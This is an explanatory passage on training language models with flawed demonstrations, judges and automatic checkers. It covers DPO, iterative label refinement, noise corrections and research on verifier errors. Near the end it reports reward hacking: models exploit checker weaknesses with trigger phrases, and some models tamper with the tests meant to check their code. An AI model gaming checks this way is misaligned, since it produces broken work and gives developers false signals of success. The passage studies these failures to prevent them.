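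The number β controls how far the model drifts from its starting point, and a large β works like a strong penalty on change. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22 with β = 1, leaving little to gain from further change. With β = 0.1 the loss is still 0.63, so training keeps changing the model.

### Why checking can beat imitation

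DPO seems more sensible than training a reward model first, since the reward model learns from the same comparisons and can't add any information to them. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that both methods produce the same model in the idealised case where the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum with both methods.

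In practice, training a reward model first usually works better than training the language model directly on human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues tested both methods on summarising posts, with the same human comparisons, starting model and optimiser. In the direct method, they used DPO to train the language model on the human comparisons. In the other, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the human comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained the language model on the best and worst. The reward-model method produced better summaries according to GPT-4o, and its lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points when they varied the number of human comparisons.

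Their explanation is that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. You can check a route through a maze by seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find one you need to know which way to turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, so a dataset can be large enough to train an accurate reward model but too small to teach the language model directly. Reinforcement learning then searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, which takes computing power but no further human data.

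Some of Swamy and colleagues' results support this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as reward models of the same size as the language model, which suggests that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second step barely helped, so the benefit does not seem to come from having more samples. They claim only that this explanation has less evidence against it than the five others they considered. They also expect the advantage to disappear with unlimited comparisons.

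The argument is about scarce data rather than wrong data, but it suggests why people who write flawed demonstrations can still be useful judges. Someone who can't write a correct database query may well notice that a query's result lists one account when several should qualify. A false belief about the subject, however, impairs their checking as much as their writing.

### When demonstrations and judgements are both unreliable

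Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, tested what happens when the same unreliable source supplies both the demonstrations and the feedback. In most of their experiments, a small language model stood in for human supervisors. They fine-tuned it on correct answers to half of the training prompts, then used its answers to the other half as unreliable demonstrations. To get an unreliable judge, they trained another copy of the small model to pick the correct answer over worse ones that the demonstrator model had written partway through its training.

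A larger model then learned from these demonstrations and judgements. The tasks were school maths problems (GSM8K), database queries (BIRD) and general instructions mixed with unsafe requests that the model should refuse (SaferPaca). The small models had 2 or 7 billion parameters and the larger ones 7 or 70 billion.

After SFT, the larger model did better than the small model whose answers it had imitated in all four combinations of task and models, much as Burns and colleagues had found for classification. But it did much worse than the same model trained on correct demonstrations, so it had also learned many of the errors.

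DPO failed to repair that damage. In each round, the larger model wrote six answers to every prompt, the judge compared them in pairs, and DPO trained on the 15% of comparisons the judge was most confident about. On the maths problems with the two smallest models, accuracy fell from 35.9% after the first round to 34.1% after the fourth. Training on all of the comparisons was worse, with 32% accuracy after one round. When the researchers substituted a judge that always chose the better answer, DPO did improve the model, even though it still started from flawed demonstrations.

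Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to overoptimization, in which training keeps raising the score that a judge or reward model would give while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. Because the score is only a rough guide to quality, the further the model moves in search of high scores, the more often it finds answers that score well for the wrong reasons. A small β gave the best results with a perfect judge but made the model worse with the unreliable one, where only a narrow range of larger values brought any gain. But a large β also stops the model from changing enough to unlearn the errors it picked up in SFT, and no setting solved both problems.

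### Iterative label refinement

Their alternative spends the same comparisons on the training data. In each round of iterative label refinement (ILR), the developer takes these steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Fine-tune a separate model on each half.
3. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it was not trained on. On its own prompts, it would tend to repeat the mistakes it had just learned.
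4. Ask the judge to compare each new answer, called a proposal, with the existing demonstration.
5. Replace the demonstration wherever the judge prefers the proposal. If there are too many such cases, replace only those where the judge is most confident, up to 15% of the dataset.
6. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the revised dataset.

The last step starts again from the pretrained model, so no penalty limits how much the new model can differ from the old one, and the new model doesn't inherit errors since removed from the dataset.

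ILR beat DPO in all four settings. On the maths problems above, it reached 38.5% after three rounds, then fell to 37.9%. That gain of only a few points left most of the gap to a model trained on correct answers. The judge's quality matters a great deal here too. With a perfect judge, the accuracy of the revised demonstrations approached or passed that of a model trained on correct answers.

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with people. Online workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, with one to two minutes for each. In other tasks, workers had 30 to 60 seconds to compare two answers, and the researchers collected 1,000 comparisons per method in each of two rounds. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the results and used GPT-4o to grade it on a separate set of instructions.

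One instruction asked for an explanation of "random forest", a machine learning method that combines many decision trees. The worker described a forest in nature that doesn't appear on maps. The model's proposal described the method, and another worker chose it as the replacement. In both rounds, workers were at least moderately confident that the proposal was better for over 20% of the instructions.

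ILR improved the model in both rounds. DPO's gains came quickly and then levelled off when β was small, and came slowly when β was large. This pattern most resembled the simulations with a reliable judge, so it is apparently easy to tell a good explanation of random forests from a bad one, even in a hurry. The study is therefore a better test of unreliable demonstrators than of unreliable judges. It also did not test a pipeline with a separate reward model, which might cope better than DPO.

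### When does replacement improve the data?

Ye and colleagues write that the demonstrations will become more accurate as long as the judge chooses the better answer more than half the time, but a short calculation shows that this is true only under a further condition.

Let $a$ be the share of demonstrations that are right, $b$ the share of proposals that are right, and $q$ the probability that the judge picks the right answer when exactly one of the two is right. Assume that all of these errors are independent. Both answers are right with probability $ab$, and then the choice doesn't matter. Exactly one is right with probability $a(1-b)+b(1-a)$, and the judge finds it with probability $q$. If both are wrong, so is the result. The accuracy after replacement is therefore

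$$ab + q\,[a(1-b)+b(1-a)].$$

With $a = 0.4$, $b = 0.5$ and $q = 0.7$, this comes to 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.55, a clear gain over 0.4. With $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.7$ and $q = 0.6$, it comes to 0.56 + 0.6 × 0.38 = 0.788, slightly below 0.8, so the data get worse even though the judge is right more than half the time. This happens because a right demonstration is paired with a wrong proposal on 24% of prompts, while a wrong demonstration is paired with a right proposal on only 14%. The judge picks the wrong proposal in 40% of the first group, or 9.6% of all prompts, and the right proposal in 60% of the second, or 8.4%.

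Setting the new accuracy above $a$ gives the accuracy that the judge needs:

$$q > \frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b)+b(1-a)}.$$

| Right demonstrations | Right proposals | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy after replacement | Judge's accuracy needed for a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 70% | 55.0% | 40.0% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 83.2% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 70% | 60% | 78.8% | 63.2% |
| 90% | 60% | 70% | 83.4% | 85.7% |

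So the claim holds whenever the proposals are at least as accurate as the demonstrations. This was usually true for Ye and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models did better than their training data. The last row applies to a developer with careful expert demonstrations and a mediocre model. In that case, a judge who is right 70% of the time would lower the accuracy of the data from 90% to 83%.

Replacing only the cases where the judge is most confident helps, since it raises $q$ for the replacements that actually happen.

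The formula's weak point is its assumption of independence. Suppose 80% of the demonstrations are right, 70% of the proposals are right, and the proposals are wrong wherever the demonstrations are wrong. Then no proposal can correct a wrong demonstration, and every mistake by the judge lowers accuracy. Even a judge who is right 90% of the time lowers it to 79%. A shared misconception has this effect, and splitting the data in two doesn't help, because both halves contain the misconception and both models learn it.

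Accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a second stage helps. When Ye and colleagues accepted proposals without using the judge, performance fell in all four settings. The formula would predict a gain if the proposals were more accurate than the demonstrations. Ye and colleagues suggest that models get worse when they train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output, an effect that counting correct answers would not detect.

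### Flipped preferences

The simplest kind of noise in comparisons is a flip, where the judge marks the worse answer as the better one. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every disagreement came from independent random flips, the noise rate would be about 16%, and by the classical formula the developer would need about 2.2 times as many comparisons as with perfect judges, which is a manageable increase. The real noise is probably more complicated, since some disagreements reflect different tastes, and judges can also agree because they share a bias.

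If the noise rate η is known, a developer can correct for random flips. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the DPO loss ℓ on each recorded pair with

$$\frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell-\eta\,\ell'}{1-2\eta},$$

where ℓ′ is the loss with the two answers swapped. On average this equals the loss on the unflipped pairs, so it does for comparisons what loss correction does for labels. The corrected version withstood flipped preferences better than ordinary DPO on film reviews and on a set of conversations about helpfulness and harm.

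Later methods need less knowledge of the noise. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) found that DPO is fairly robust to poor answers in the data but vulnerable to flipped preference pairs, and added a parameter that adjusts each pair's weight. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows for uncertainty about each preference and aims to be less conservative than earlier methods of this type.

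These corrections helped little in Ye and colleagues' experiments. After four rounds with their unreliable judge, ordinary DPO reached 34.1%, Chowdhury and colleagues' version 33.9%, and the best of three robust variants 35.3%, compared with 37.9% for ILR. A judge built from a small language model repeatedly favors the same kinds of wrong answer rather than flipping preferences at random, so no single noise rate describes its errors.

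### Random errors in automatic checks

The programs that check answers during reinforcement learning can make two kinds of mistake. A false accept rewards a wrong answer, and a false reject denies a right answer its reward.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random mistakes do to a popular algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Answers above the average become more probable and the others less so. The deciding quantity is

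$$J = 1 - \text{false accept rate} - \text{false reject rate},$$

which is the probability that the checker accepts a right answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If $J$ is positive, right answers earn more on average and gradually take over. If it is negative, wrong answers do. At zero the model drifts. Noise slows learning down, so that at $J$ = 0.5 training takes roughly twice as many steps, but in this theory the model ends up in the same place. If both error rates equal η, then $J$ is 1 − 2η, the same factor that governs random label noise.

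Experiments on Python programming confirmed the turning point at zero. Other experiments show a good deal of tolerance above it. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the two error rates in a programming task. The table gives each run's highest average test score, where 1 is perfect.

| False rejects | 5% false accepts | 30% false accepts | 50% false accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
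| 30% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

In the bottom right corner, $J$ is zero, so the rewards carry no information about which programs work. The score of 0.78 there probably reflects what the model could already do. Reporting each run's best score inflates all of these figures, and nearly every cell comes from a single run.

Tolerance varies widely between models. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such errors. In one, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 5% to 72% on a standard maths test with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 76% without noise. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another study, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi point out that this study stopped training at a fixed point and penalised drift from the starting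 model, which could turn a delay in learning into a permanent loss.

### The dispute over wrong answer keys

Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen maths model by rewarding it for matching wrong answers, and its accuracy came within 5% of what it reached when rewarded for correct ones. Random rewards raised its score on the same test by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the answer key that was supposed to be wrong and found that many of its answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had not recognised the same answer in a different format. They removed 16% of the key for this reason. The model trained on the rest scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than one trained with a correct key, and no better than one rewarded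 only for putting its answer in a box.

The effect of the random rewards is still unexplained. They did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the Qwen model had seen the test during pretraining, since it could complete over half of the problems when given the first 60% of each. Its results on that test are therefore a poor guide to how much noise training tolerates in general. Zhu and Kang used the same model but found similar losses on competition problems published after it was built.

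Randomly flipped rewards and wrong answer keys can have very different effects at the same noise rate. When rewards flip at random, right answers still receive more reward on average. When the key for a question is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts exactly the answers that repeat the key's mistake, so $J$ for that question is zero or negative even if the average across questions is good. Zhu and Kang took their wrong keys from the model's own answers, so the model found them easily. It received far more reward from the wrong keys than from the correct ones, and became more confident in its original errors. A correction for random noise didn't help, even when it used the true noise rate. Using random numbers as keys was even worse, and lowered the model's accuracy well below its starting level. Hardly any answer matches such a key, so the simple theory doesn't predict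 this drop.

In the most telling experiment on flawed demonstrations, Zhu and Kang took 600 training questions from BIRD, found faults in 372 and corrected those. They then trained five models twice, once with the original queries as the answer key and once with the corrected ones. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original key. The second stage compared their answers with human demonstrations, so it passed on the demonstrators' errors. A developer who uses the same flawed answers for SFT and for checking has only one source of information.

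### Errors the model can learn to trigger

Demonstrations stay the same while a model trains on them. In a feedback stage, the judge scores new answers as the model produces them, and training makes the answers it accepts more common. If the judge accepts a type of wrong answer that is rare at first, that type can therefore become frequent.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors in a checker for sums with decimals. Random errors and most systematic false rejects only delayed learning. In the extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, and one model learned to answer in Chinese and then learned arithmetic.

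Systematic false accepts were worse. One version of the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and another accepted any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report that a model reached 85.6% accuracy with a perfect checker, but stalled at 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker and fell to 0.6% with the "python" checker.

The words had different effects because they appeared in different kinds of answers. Answers that began with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, while answers with "python" contained something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues measured how much better or worse than average the answers with a given phrase were before training. Common phrases that appeared in worse answers led to collapse, and phrases that appeared in better answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases that appeared in worse answers mostly disappeared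 before they could do harm.

The checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of how well the model ended up. When the checker accepted any result close enough to the right one, accuracy reached a plateau. When it accepted near misses on only one side of the right result, it made fewer false accepts at first, but the model ended up worse, probably because it learned to give answers that were too high or too low. Using a perfect checker on every tenth step mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required one on every second step.

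Real checkers have such weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report that on one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a judge rejected 16% of right answers and accepted 34% of wrong ones. If these errors were random, theory predicts that training with the judge would take about twice as long but teach the same thing. But some language models also accept answers that consist of a single symbol or a stock opening. In one experiment, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

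### Where a second stage adds nothing or does harm

If a second stage helps because checking is easier than writing, it shouldn't help where the two are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge. Training on the model's own ranked answers improved the win rate by about one point at most. They then scored full-length summaries by how many words each shared, in order, with a particular reference summary. To judge well by that standard, a reward model has to have learned the reference, and a model that has learned the reference can write it out. The extra stage brought no improvement. The same is often true of short factual answers, because a judge who doesn't know the capital of France can't check the answer any better than write it.

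A judge also can't reward the right answer if the model never gives it. Rad and colleagues' equations show that an answer with zero probability stays at zero, and the same is nearly true of a very rare one. If SFT on a shared misconception has left the right answer with a probability of 0.1%, a group of 16 sampled answers will contain it less than 2% of the time. In the other groups every answer is wrong, so even a perfect checker gives them all the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from them. New demonstrations from someone who knows the answer would help more.

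Letting the model judge itself fails for a related reason. Some methods use the model's most common answer as the answer key. This can help on small sets of problems, but Gupta and Joshi report that in longer training every such method they reviewed eventually collapsed. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising. Supplying correct answers for a fifth of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they picked them at random.

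A fairly accurate judge can still do harm. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, and those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The threshold will differ between tasks, and it doesn't account for errors that the model can learn to trigger.

The second stage can also magnify errors that would do little harm after SFT alone. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 1.2% of the demonstrations cheated by tampering with the test that was supposed to check them. At that rate, a model trained only to imitate the demonstrations would seldom cheat. But cheating earned full reward during reinforcement learning, and two of the six models began cheating within 100 steps and stopped solving the problems. Filtering the demonstrations by whether they solved the problem, rather than whether they passed the test, removed the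 effect.
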